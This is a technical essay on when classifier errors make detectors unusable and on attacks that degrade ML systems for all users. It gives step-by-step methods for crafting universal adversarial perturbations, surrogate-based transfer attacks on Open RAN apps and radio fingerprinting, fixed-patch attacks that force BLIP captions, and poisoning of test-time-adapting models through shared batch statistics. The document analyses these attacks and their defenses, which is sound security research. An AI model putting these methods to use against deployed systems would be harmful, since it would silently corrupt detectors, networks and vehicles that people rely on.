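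By the break-even formula, when half of all mail is spam and the filter catches between 80% and 100% of it, the filter breaks even at a 10% false positive rate if a false alarm is eight to ten times as bad as a miss. The remark is therefore right for anyone who minds losing a legitimate message more than about ten times as much as seeing a spam message. That seems plausible for business mail that the filter deletes, but it is less obvious for newsletters that the filter moves to a folder.

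A spam filter saves its owner little work once he searches the spam folder by hand. In practice, the filter may become unusable at the false positive rate where he stops trusting the folder and starts to check it, and this rate could be well below 10%.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers use the same comparison to decide whether a diagnostic model is worth having. They call it decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies the method to screening for opioid misuse, gives the central quantity as

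net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)·pt/(1 − pt)

Here n is the number of patients, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The threshold probability pt is the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating a patient and not. At that point, the expected gain from treating the disease equals the expected loss from treating a healthy person, so pt/(1 − pt) is the ratio of the loss to the gain. The formula uses this ratio to convert false positives into the same unit as true positives.

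For a filter, TP/n is π·TPR, FP/n is (1 − π)·FPR, and pt/(1 − pt) is cFP/cFN. Treating nobody corresponds to delivering all mail and has a net benefit of zero. The filter's net benefit is therefore positive exactly when its false positive rate is below the break-even limit. Decision curve analysis also requires a model to beat treating everybody, which corresponds to blocking all mail.

The cost ratio can be easier to judge when expressed as pt. If an owner considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, the filter should block a message only if it is at least 91% likely to be spam. If the owner considers it fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%. Medical thresholds tend to be much lower, because a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary test. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5%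 to 30% for referring a sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

In most applications, nobody knows the exact ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls the underlying gains and losses impossible to measure. Researchers therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds to see where the model beats both trivial strategies.

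The owner of an attacked filter can do the same with a range of cost ratios. If half of all mail is again spam, a filter that catches 80% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail is worth having as long as a false alarm costs less than 80 times as much as a miss. An attack that raises the filter's false positive rate to 10% lowers that limit to 8. An owner who puts the ratio between 20 and 50 can then conclude that the filter is unusable, while one who puts it between 2 and 5 is still better off with the filter. Only an owner whose range includes 8 needs a better estimate of the costs.

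### Rare events

Intrusion detectors have a harder time than spam filters because attacks are rare compared with ordinary network traffic. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that this makes the false alarm rate the factor that limits such a system's performance. The quantity that matters to the person reading the alerts is the share of them that are true, also called the positive predictive value (PPV):

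PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 events are harmful and a detector catches 99 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also raises 999 false alerts, so about 9% of its alerts are true. If the rate is 10%, it raises 9,990 false alerts, and only about 1% of its alerts are true. People who overlook the base rate, here one harmful event in 1,000, tend to expect nearly all the alerts from a "99% accurate" detector to be true.

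A low PPV alone doesn't make a detector unusable. At the 1% false positive rate, the operator reads about ten false alerts for every true one, which is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than reading ten false alerts. At 10%, the operator reads about 101 false alerts for every true one, which may still be acceptable if a missed attack can shut down the company.

Security teams do seem to put up with a very low share of true alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organization in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts had to do with real attacks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a team that reported raising its "true positive rate" from 7% to 33% with a new method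 of ranking alerts. If this means the share of alerts that were true, as seems likely, the team had previously kept working with alerts that were about 93% false.

The break-even formula leaves out the limit on how many alerts people can read. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single detection tool at one company, including those from an attack they simulated. At one minute each, reading them would take 251 hours, which is more than six full-time analysts work in a week. The company also ran other detection tools.

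Suppose that the 100,000 events in the earlier example, 100 of them harmful, occur in one day and that the analysts can read 500 alerts a day. They can keep up only if the false positive rate stays below about 0.4%. At 1%, there are 1,098 alerts, and if the analysts pick 500 at random, they see about 45 of the 99 true ones. At 10%, they see about five, so the organization notices only about 5% of attacks even though the detector still catches 99%. An attacker who floods the analysts with false alerts can therefore hide a real intrusion without disguising it, and in this case an availability attack has the same effect as an integrity attack.

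Ranking the alerts helps because analysts can read the most suspicious ones first. Uetz and colleagues tested five ranking rules on eight sets of alerts, based on signs such as how rare an alert is and how many kinds of alert one machine has set off within a short time. They scored each ranking by the probability that a true alert ranks above a false one (AUROC). A weighted combination of the ranking rules averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the severity level that comes with each detection rule and 0.5 for no ranking.

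At a score of 0.92, an average of 8% of the false alerts still rank above a true one. In the example, that is about 80 false alerts at a false positive rate of 1%, which the analysts can manage, and about 800 at a rate of 10%, which is more than they can read in a day. Good ranking considerably raises the false positive rate that analysts can handle, but a high enough rate still overwhelms them. These scores also come from alerts that nobody had designed to defeat the ranking, and an attacker who knew the rules could try to set off rare and varied false alerts.

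### What people do with unreliable alarms

A detector that only advises people can make them perform worse than they would alone, because they waste time on its false alarms or trust it when it is silent. In a 2007 synthesis of experiments on automated aids, such as collision warnings for pilots, Wickens and Dixon examined 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They concluded that an aid tended to be worse than no aid if its reliability, the share of all events it classified correctly, was below about 0.70. This corresponds to an error rate above about 0.30.

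In *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how the figure was calculated. By their count, the comparisons came from 16 studies. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison, usually as −1 if the aid made performance significantly worse, 0 if there was no significant difference and 1 if it made performance significantly better. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

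Rein and colleagues objected to this scoring because statistical significance depends heavily on how many people take part in a study. They also found that some of the studies lacked a suitable comparison without the aid. Their own analysis used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. For each comparison, they calculated an effect size d, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, and fitted the line

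d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the earlier result, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

The crossover also depends on only two of the 12 studies. They are the only ones that found an aid made people worse, and without them the line has no crossover to estimate. The same research group carried out both, using similar flying tasks. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), from the same research tradition, reports a counterexample in which an aid with a reliability of only 0.6 helped people to spot military targets when the task was very difficult. This fits the idea that a usability threshold depends on the alternative, since someone who does badly alone can gain even from an unreliable aid.

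Rein and colleagues also looked for thresholds in the aid's false alarm rate and PPV, which would be more useful for judging availability attacks. They found no reliable relationship between PPV and performance. Higher false alarm rates seemed to go with worse performance, but the trend reversed when they removed four influential comparisons.

One of the two studies in which aids did harm suggests that false alarms can be more damaging than misses. It tested two aids, both 60% reliable, on people flying a simulated aircraft. One aid caught every real event but gave a false alarm in 80% of harmless cases, and it made performance much worse, with effect sizes below −2. The other gave no false alarms but missed 80% of real events, and its effects were −1.01 and +0.37, neither statistically significant. In the other study, on operating drones, aids prone to false alarms and aids prone to misses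 did about equally badly.

#### Do these figures carry over?

The 0.70 figure is a poor guide when the events to be detected are rare. The intrusion detector with a 10% false positive rate classifies 90% of events correctly, well above 0.70, but 99% of its alerts are false. A detector that never raises an alert would have a reliability of 99.9%.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem while evaluating software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close to each other. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger, so the software's reliability depends on how many of these easy cases the evaluator counts. When they counted a large set of easy cases, the reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover, which made the software good enough, but when they counted none, it was below the whole interval and the software was far too unreliable.

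Both syntheses included only experiments in which people could see all the information that the aid used, so they could check its advice. When a spam filter deletes a message, the user can't check the decision, and any error takes effect immediately. The break-even formula is a better guide for spam filters, and it gives 0.70 only by coincidence. If a filter catches 80% of spam and receives equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a reliability of 0.70 means a false positive rate of 40%. This is the break-even point only if a false alarm is exactly twice as harmful as a miss. If it is ten times as harmful, the filter has to be right 86% of the time to break even.

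*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) had people judge simulated alarms from an intrusion detector. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The experiment can show how performance differs between these two rates, but not the rate at which people would be better off without a detector, because neither group worked without one.

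There may be no sharp point at which people give up on a system. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments and found that the higher the PPV, the more often people act on alarms without checking them. People also check the automation's advice against other information more often as the automation gets worse. In Schuler's own experiments, people adjusted to the rate of true alarms from trial to trial. An attack that raises the false positive rate would then take effect gradually, as users spend more time checking true alarms and ignore more of them. In the break-even formula, each alarm takes more time to handle and users act on a smaller share of harmful events, so the filter's break-even false positive rate falls while its actual rate rises towards it.

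Ndichu and colleagues describe alert fatigue in a similar way, tracking the share of alerts that nobody gets to, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds a tolerance that differs from site to site, and their survey doesn't propose a general value. Fatigued analysts may suppress whole categories of alerts or read only those marked as severe, which leaves gaps an attacker can use. An operator who measures only how many alerts the analysts close could mistake these shortcuts for an improvement.

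### What official texts require

Regulators and standards bodies have not set a general limit either. In their NIST taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on risk tolerance, the level of risk an organization or society will accept, because that level depends heavily on the application. Even for a single application, Rein and colleagues could not settle on a firm criterion and concluded that they needed input from air traffic operations to set one.

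Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but not ordinary spam filters. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors.

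A buyer told that a system is 95% accurate would know that its error rate on clean data is 5%, but not the error rate at which to stop using it. To work that out, the buyer would also need to know the error rate for each class, the share of inputs that will be harmful where the system runs, how much damage each of the two kinds of error does, and how well whatever replaced the system would perform.

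## Can perturbed inputs make a deployed model fail on most of what it sees?

A perturbation computed for one photograph usually does little when added to another. To make a classifier fail on most of its inputs, an attacker would therefore have to intercept every input, compute a new perturbation for it and pass on the altered version in time for the system to use it. PGD and similar methods can push the error rate on attacked inputs close to 100%, but those inputs remain a small share of the total unless the attacker controls the whole input stream and can compute perturbations fast enough.

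Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, measured how hard it is to alter inputs as fast as they arrive. They attacked apps that help to run a mobile phone network built to the Open RAN design, which lets operators install other companies' software on the controller that manages their base stations. One app has one second to decide from a spectrogram, a picture of radio power by frequency and time, whether a jammer is interfering with the network. The researchers altered the spectrograms with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single step. With one of the neural networks they used to compute the changes, FGSM took four seconds per spectrogram, so 87.5% of spectrograms reached the app unaltered. The largest of these changes lowered the app's accuracy to 22% on the altered spectrograms. By the operational error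 formula, an attacker who reaches only 12.5% of the inputs raises the overall error rate by less than ten percentage points.

A faster processor would narrow this gap, but an attacker can also avoid it by using a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that causes errors on most inputs. He computes it in advance and then only has to add it to each input as it arrives, though he still needs a way to alter the inputs.

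### How an attacker finds a universal perturbation

The attacker looks for a change u that satisfies two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε  and  Pr[C(x + u) ≠ C(x)] ≥ 1 − ζ

Here C is the classifier, x is an input drawn at random from the stream, ε is the size limit on the perturbation, and ζ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate. If ζ is 0.2, the perturbation has to change the classifier's answer on at least 80% of inputs.

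Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the standard method in "Universal adversarial perturbations", which they posted in 2016 and published in 2017. The attacker collects a sample of inputs, sets u to zero and goes through the sample one input at a time:

1. Add the current u to the input xᵢ. If the classifier's answer changes, go on to the next input.
2. If the answer stays the same, find the smallest extra change r for which C(xᵢ + u + r) ≠ C(xᵢ).
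3. Add r to u, and bring the result back within the size limit: u ← P(u + r).

He repeats the whole pass until the fooling rate on the sample is high enough or he runs out of time.

For step 2, the original method uses an algorithm called DeepFool. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and decides between them by the sign of a score f. DeepFool treats the score as a linear function near the current point z = xᵢ + u. The shortest move that brings a linear score to zero is

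r = −f(z)·∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²

Real scores are curved, so DeepFool repeats this move until the score changes sign. In step 3, the projection P depends on how the attacker measures size. If the limit applies to the overall length of u, P shrinks the whole vector to length ε. If it applies to each value separately, P clips every value to between −ε and ε.

This loop is not guaranteed to succeed. A change that makes the model fail on one input can undo an earlier change that worked on another. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* that the updates often conflict, which makes the search oscillate. A perturbation may also work only on the sample used to find it. A live system will receive only new inputs, so the attacker has to test the perturbation on inputs that were not used in the search.

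The perturbations in the original paper passed this test. The researchers computed them from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and tried them on 50,000 others. With no color value changed by more than 10 out of 255, the fooling rate ranged from 78% to 94% across six networks.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy directly. Its attack uses an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by how many images it makes the classifier get wrong, with a penalty for exceeding the size limit, and then recombines and randomly mutates the better ones. After 64 rounds, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50, from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet and from 81.1% to 58.2% for ViT-B/16, a newer design called a vision transformer.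 Few owners could use a classifier that gets more than two images in three wrong, as ResNet-50 did. It was still far better than a fixed answer, which would be wrong about 99.9% of the time with 1,000 equally common classes, but most owners would have a better alternative than a fixed answer.

### Why one change works on many inputs

A linear classifier gives the simplest explanation. Let its score be f(x) = w·x + b, where x has d values and w holds their weights, and let the sign of the score decide between two classes. Adding u gives

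f(x + u) = f(x) + w·u

so u shifts the score of every input by the same amount. If the attacker may change each value by up to ε, he gets the largest shift by moving every value in the direction that its weight favors. The shift is then ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and thousands of tiny changes add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, their typical shift is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 128 for a spectrogram of 128 × 128 values.

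The same equation limits the damage. A shift that turns harmless inputs into false positives also moves harmful inputs further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. As the shift grows, the classifier ends up giving every input the same answer. Its error rate then approaches the share of inputs for which that answer is wrong, which is 50% when the two classes are equally common.

Although neural networks are not linear, they often fail in a similar way, as the "dominant" labels in the original paper suggest. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a particularly clear case in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They attacked classifiers that tell ten wireless devices apart by the slight signal distortions that manufacturing flaws in their transmitters cause. As the researchers increased the power of a universal perturbation,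 its success rate rose to 90% and stopped there. By then the classifier attributed every packet to the same device, so it was right only about packets that really came from that device, and it was no more accurate than guessing.

The direction that changes a neural network's answer most quickly varies from input to input, so a universal perturbation can work only if these directions have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these directions for many images and found that they lay largely within a small part of the space of possible changes. A random vector from a 100-dimensional part of that space changed about 38% of the answers, while one of the same length from the whole space changed about 10%.

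#### From one model to another

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes universal perturbations as "doubly universal" because they often work on other networks as well as on other inputs. Networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between classes. An attacker can therefore train a substitute for the victim's network, called a surrogate, and use it to compute the perturbation.

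Ma and colleagues tested this on six networks of three kinds. Perturbations made using one recurrent network, a type that processes a signal step by step, caused errors on 87% to 90% of packets in the other recurrent networks. Those made using their main convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, succeeded on only 57% of packets against a version with two fewer layers, but on 81% against one of the recurrent networks. The researchers attribute the differences to how similar the networks' designs are, but that doesn't explain the 81%. The recurrent networks may have been easier to attack. When the attacker knew everything about the victim, a perturbation with one ten-thousandth of the signal's power succeeded on about 80% of packets against one recurrent network, while a similar success rate against the convolutional network required about one fortieth.

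### Inputs that have to obey rules

An attacker can usually change each color value in a photograph independently, but this is not true of a record of network traffic. If he changes the number of packets or the total number of bytes, the average packet size has to change with them, or the record is plainly false. Nishad and colleagues looked for the smallest universal perturbation δ that satisfies such rules, written as

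minimize ½‖δ‖²  subject to  g(xᵢ + δ) ≤ b  and  yᵢ·f(xᵢ + δ) < 0

for every record xᵢ in the sample. The function g encodes the rules, and the last condition says that the score has the wrong sign, with yᵢ = ±1 as the true label. Their method adds a penalty for each condition that fails and increases its weight as long as the condition keeps failing. It updates δ from all the records together, which avoids much of the oscillation in the original loop. Where nobody had written down the rules, as for two water plants, the researchers inferred them by finding a weighted sum of the readings that stays near zero in normal operation.

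They assumed the attacker knew the classifier completely. They tested the universal attacks on 3,000 correctly classified normal records per dataset. An attack on a record counted as a success only if the altered record got the wrong label and obeyed the rules. All the attacks in the table had the same size limit.

| Type of data | One perturbation for all records | The 2017 method | A new perturbation for each record |
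|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 2.9% | 0% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic | 58.3% | 4.4% | 83.8% |
| Traffic from medical devices | 75.4% | 0% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 49.6% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution plant | 12.2% | 0% | 25.6% |

Using the same change for every record therefore makes the attack much less effective, and almost completely ineffective for loan applications. For traffic from medical devices, the universal attack still gives a false positive rate of about 75% on the records it alters. In the earlier example, where analysts can handle a false positive rate of at most 0.4%, an attacker could exceed that limit by altering only about 0.5% of normal traffic, even if the detector otherwise made no false alarms.

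The zeros in the table probably understate the threat to availability. Nishad and colleagues mention that industrial plants often check the rules separately and treat a violation as a sign of trouble. Breaking a rule is therefore a failure only for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who wants to overwhelm the operators with false alarms succeeds by breaking rules, which is much easier than hiding an attack.

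Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the attacker more tightly. Their intrusion detector used 76 features of each network connection, and the attacker could freely change only five: the number of packets and the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. They recalculated eight other features, such as bytes per second, and left the rest unchanged. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. With changes of up to 4% of a feature's range, the detector missed about 90% of attacks, and its accuracy fell from 99.78% to about 65%. A program that called every record harmless would have been 62% accurate, because 62% of the test records were harmless.

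The attacker perturbed only his own malicious traffic, so the false positive rate did not rise. If availability attacks are defined by the false positives they cause, this was an integrity attack, even though it made the detector nearly useless. By the break-even formula, a detector that catches a tenth as many attacks must raise no more than a tenth as many false positives to be worth using.

Two methods that compute a new perturbation for each record made the detector miss only about 40% of attacks under the same restrictions. An attacker who can choose a different change for each record can also use the same change for all of them, so the best per-record attack must do at least as well as the best universal one. The two methods evidently failed to find it. Zhang and colleagues had trained their perturbation for a different goal, making the network respond to an altered record much as it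 responds to the perturbation alone. At the largest perturbation size, the correlation between the two responses was about 0.82, which suggests that the network's response depended mostly on the perturbation rather than the record.

### Phone networks and driving

The phone network experiments assumed an attacker who knows much less. In the attack by Gajjar and colleagues, the attacker has a malicious app on the network's controller. The app can read the victim app's inputs and outputs and, because of careless permissions, write to the data that the apps share. The attacker uses the observed outputs to train a surrogate model, computes a universal perturbation on the surrogate and adds it to the victim's inputs.

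With the best surrogate, this lowered the jammer detector's accuracy to 37.3% at the largest size the researchers tested, which is worse than random guessing. At two fifths of that size, accuracy was still 89.2%. The researchers also ran the attack on a working radio testbed with a real jammer, using a different surrogate. Normally the detector detects the interference and the network switches to a more robust data encoding. Under attack, the detector often missed the interference, so the network kept its fixed encoding, and users got more transmission errors and lower speeds.

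A second app saves power by switching off cells, the units of a base station that each serve an area, when demand is low. It chooses among six actions, and some mistakes do more harm than others, so the researchers changed step 2 of the loop to require one particular wrong answer t:

C(xᵢ + u + r) = t

With the most effective surrogate, the app chose a wrong action 90% of the time and the attacker's preferred action 69% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the app achieved rates of 95% and 79%. In an emulated network, the classification errors caused by the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at peak hours. Their users moved to the cell that covers the whole area, and download speeds dropped abruptly.

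Driving models output numbers instead of classes, so an attacker tries to push the numbers as far as possible in a harmful direction. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks that convert camera images directly into steering and acceleration. With full knowledge of the networks, it computed one perturbation per video clip to steer the car to the right and speed it up. On simulated clips, with color values changed by at most 2 out of 255, the average steering error was 29.2° for one network and 25.6° for another, and the predicted speeds were off by about 20 km/h. On real video, the errors were only 3.54° and 11 km/h, even though color values could change by up to 5. The network in that test also used motion information that the attack left unaltered, which may have made it harder to mislead.

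These figures are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a car on the road. Each clip had between 15 and 66 frames, and the researchers tested each perturbation on the same frames used to compute it. Each perturbation was therefore universal only within a few seconds of known video. The frames were also recordings, so a wrong steering command never changed the next frame. In a moving car, errors might build up until the car left its lane, or the network might correct them once the view changed.

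### At the sensor

In all of these attacks on cameras and networks, the researchers added the perturbation to data already inside a computer. An attacker without access to the computer may still be able to reach the sensor. A translucent sticker on a camera lens, for instance, alters every image in roughly the same way. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed stickers with a pattern of faint dots that made an image classifier mistake objects of one chosen class for another, a much narrower aim than failure on most inputs.

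General failure is harder to cause with a sticker because anything on the lens is far out of focus. Each dot appears in the image as a soft blot, so the attacker can't reproduce a pattern that differs from pixel to pixel. He controls the position, size and color of a few dots, rather than the roughly 150,000 separate color values in a typical ImageNet input. This matters because, as the linear example shows, much of a universal perturbation's strength comes from adding up a very large number of small changes.

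Parekh shows how much an attacker could do with precise control over a small part of an image. He attacked BLIP, a program that captions photographs and processes each one as 577 small square patches. Changing the same seven patches in the same way in every photograph made BLIP write a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time. With three patches, the rate ranged from 14% for a caption about bulbs to 80% for one about a bottle.

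This attack required full knowledge of the model but only 20 photographs. The test sets had only 50 photographs each, so a 95% result is uncertain by about six percentage points. Parekh was interested in forcing offensive captions, but a program that gives nearly every photograph the same caption is also useless to a blind person who relies on it. Again, he added the patches digitally. Dirt or damage on a camera's sensor could mark the same few patches in every photograph, but an attacker would have to open the camera to put a precise pattern there.

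### Adversarial signals and plain jamming

Anyone with a transmitter can add a signal to what a radio receiver picks up. Attackers usually deny service by jamming the receiver with noise. Ma and colleagues found that white noise at one thousandth of the signal's power had hardly any effect, while a universal perturbation of equal power made one of the recurrent networks misidentify 88.2% of packets, even though the attacker knew neither the network nor its training data.

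In the most demanding test, the attacker trained the surrogate on different devices and a different version of the network, and the attack had to work in real time and on later days. The attack still caused a convolutional network to misidentify 81.7% of packets. In a separate test, perturbations from August 2022 worked about as well on signals recorded in January 2023, so an attacker would not have to update them often.

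The linear example predicts this kind of advantage, because noise needs about √d times the amplitude to shift the score as far. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so for a 128 × 128 spectrogram the noise would need roughly 16,000 times the power. The real advantage depends on the network, but it can clearly be large.

The adversarial signal looks even better, however, when the two attacks are compared by the power each needs to stop the service, which is a fairer test than equal power. A jammer tries to stop the receiver from decoding packets at all, rather than to confuse a fingerprint classifier. That takes much stronger noise, particularly with LoRa, the long-range, low-power radio system in these tests.

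But Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the spectrogram after the receiver had aligned the signal, corrected its frequency and removed most of the effects of the path through the air. Unlike a jamming signal, a transmitted perturbation would have to survive all of these steps, and the power ratio in the experiment doesn't show how strong a transmitter that would take.

Jammers can also save power without fooling a classifier. Gajjar and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone with permission to read a network's live statistics passed them to an outside jammer. The jammer transmitted only at the right moments and did about as much harm as one that is always on, while using much less energy.

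### Easier ways to deny service

For an attacker who only wants an outage, the more recent experiments mostly support Barreno and colleagues' 2010 objection that someone who can't influence training has easier ways to deny service. The phone network attack requires a malicious app with permission to alter shared data. Gajjar and colleagues themselves cite work in which approved apps misused unprotected interfaces to interfere directly with how the network schedules traffic, which doesn't require training a surrogate. Similarly, an attacker with enough access to alter every frame of a car's video feed or put a sticker on a lens could cut the feed or cover the lens instead.

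The objection is weaker if the attacker wants the failure to go unnoticed. An operator knows at once when a camera goes dark and can switch to a fallback, but if the images look normal and the classifier gets most of them wrong, the operator keeps acting on its answers until someone checks them. The total damage depends on how long that takes and may well exceed that of an outage. Such attackers include the competitor who wants a business to lose its orders without noticing, and someone who wants a phone network to switch off the wrong cells while its equipment appears to be working properly.

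The easier methods also don't always serve the attacker's purpose. Flooding a network does not by itself get malicious traffic past an intrusion detector. A flood of false alerts can hide an intrusion, but it also makes analysts aware that something is wrong. An adversarial radio signal might let a weak, battery-powered transmitter do what would otherwise take a strong jammer, which is easier to locate. It is still uncertain whether this works outside the laboratory.

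### Adversarial training

The most common defense is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from perturbed examples with their correct labels. In its standard form, the training procedure looks for the rule f that minimizes

Σ max ℓ(y, f(x + δ)), with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At each step, an attack such as PGD approximates the maximum by finding a damaging change for each training example. The procedure then adjusts the classifier to classify the altered examples correctly. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. Nishad and colleagues mention work that reduces the computation by using one universal perturbation for many examples.

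In their original CIFAR-10 experiments, Madry and colleagues used adversarial training to raise accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. By the operational error formula, the adversarially trained classifier makes fewer errors overall than the standard one only if the attacker alters more than about 16% of the inputs.

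These figures come from attacks that choose a new change for each photograph. A universal perturbation of the same size can cause at most as many errors as the best of those attacks, so the trained classifier would probably make fewer errors against it. An undefended classifier would also make fewer errors, though, so it isn't clear that the defense would be worthwhile when a smaller share of photographs is attacked.

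Gajjar and colleagues tried adversarial training on the jammer detector, adding 10,500 spectrograms with perturbations of seven different sizes to 1,500 clean ones. To defeat the trained detector, the attacker had to increase the average size of the perturbation by 0.16. Defensive distillation, which tries to smooth the boundaries between classes, forced an increase of 0.05. The perturbation that had brought the undefended detector down to 37.3% had an average size of 0.159, so adversarial training roughly doubled the size the attacker needed. The attack could still succeed once the average size reached 0.35.

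For the power-saving app, adversarial training generally worked better than distillation, except against small perturbations, where distillation did better. That test favored the defender, because the perturbed training examples came from the same surrogate that the attacker used. A real operator would have to guess what the attacker's perturbations look like. An attacker who doesn't have to hide the perturbations can also make them larger than the ones the defender trained on.

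An operator deciding whether to use adversarial training should also consider how long a universal attack would last. A malicious app or a pattern on a lens alters every input while it is in place and none before or after. If inputs arrive at a steady rate, the share of a year's inputs that are attacked equals the share of the year that the attack lasts. With the accuracies that Madry and colleagues measured, the adversarially trained classifier makes fewer errors over the year only if the attack lasts more than about 57 days. An operator who can find and remove the source sooner than that is better off with the ordinary classifier, unless errors during an attack do much more harm than errors at other times.

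## Can an attacker's inputs cause errors for other users?

An attacker can cause errors for other users if incoming data can change something the system stores and uses for everyone, such as a set of statistics, a document collection, a request template or a list of blocked addresses. After a few hostile inputs change it, the system mishandles harmless inputs that the attacker never touched.

If an attacker's inputs also raise the error rate on inputs he doesn't alter, he can raise the overall error rate by much more than the share of inputs he attacks. These attacks fit the NIST definition of an availability breakdown well, because they interfere with other users' access even when the attacker sends only his own inputs.

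### Models that adapt to incoming data

A classifier trained on clear photographs makes more errors on foggy ones. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this by adjusting the model to the unlabeled inputs that arrive during use, usually one batch at a time. Its simplest form works on the network's batch normalization layers, which convert each internal value z to

z′ = γ·(z − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

Here μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, γ and β are numbers the network has learned, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network uses the mean and variance of its training data. An adapting network recalculates them from the current batch, so if fog lowers every value, subtracting the new mean corrects for the drop. The converted value of each input therefore depends on all the other inputs in the batch.

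Suppose a batch has ten inputs, five from a class with z = −1 and five from a class with z = 1, and the classifier decides by the sign of z′. Let γ be 1 and β and c be 0. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the classifier gets every input right. Now suppose an attacker supplies one of the inputs with z = 1 and raises its z to 20. The mean becomes 1.9 and the variance 37.3. For the other four inputs in that class, z′ becomes (1 − 1.9)/6.1, or −0.15, so the classifier gets four of the other nine inputs in the batch wrong. Any value above 11 would cause the same errors, because it would move the mean above 1.

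A real attacker has to find pixels that shift the statistics of many layers in a harmful direction, because he can't set internal values directly. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does this with a version of PGD. At each step, the attack calculates the batch's statistics with the hostile images included, measures the penalty for wrong answers on everyone else's images, and changes the hostile images to increase that penalty.

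On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur and bad weather, 20 hostile images in a batch of 200 raised the error on the other images from 47.8% to 79.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, 40 hostile images in 200 raised the error on other users' images from 10.7% to 28.0%. The hostile images could affect the others only through statistics shared across the batch.

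Some methods also update γ and β so that the model gives more confident answers. One of them, TENT, did only slightly better on ImageNet-C, where the attack raised its error from 45.5% to 75.0%. These updates carry over to later batches, so the error rate can stay high after the hostile inputs stop.

#### What the attacker has to know

Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had extensive access. He knew the model's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch. To raise the overall error, he also used those images' correct labels. The researchers suggest that a malicious insider, for example, might have this access.

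Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that a customer of a cloud service sees only his own queries and the answers to them. The parameters also change with each batch, so he can't keep querying the same model while he searches for a good attack. Su and colleagues gave the attacker only the original model and his own queries. He trained a surrogate to imitate the live model's answers, then used it to craft inputs that produce internal values similar to those produced by ordinary data. The attack worked about as well with the surrogate as with access to the live model. Under these restrictions, Su and colleagues found the adapting models more robust than earlier work had suggested, although their attack outperformed the earlier ones.

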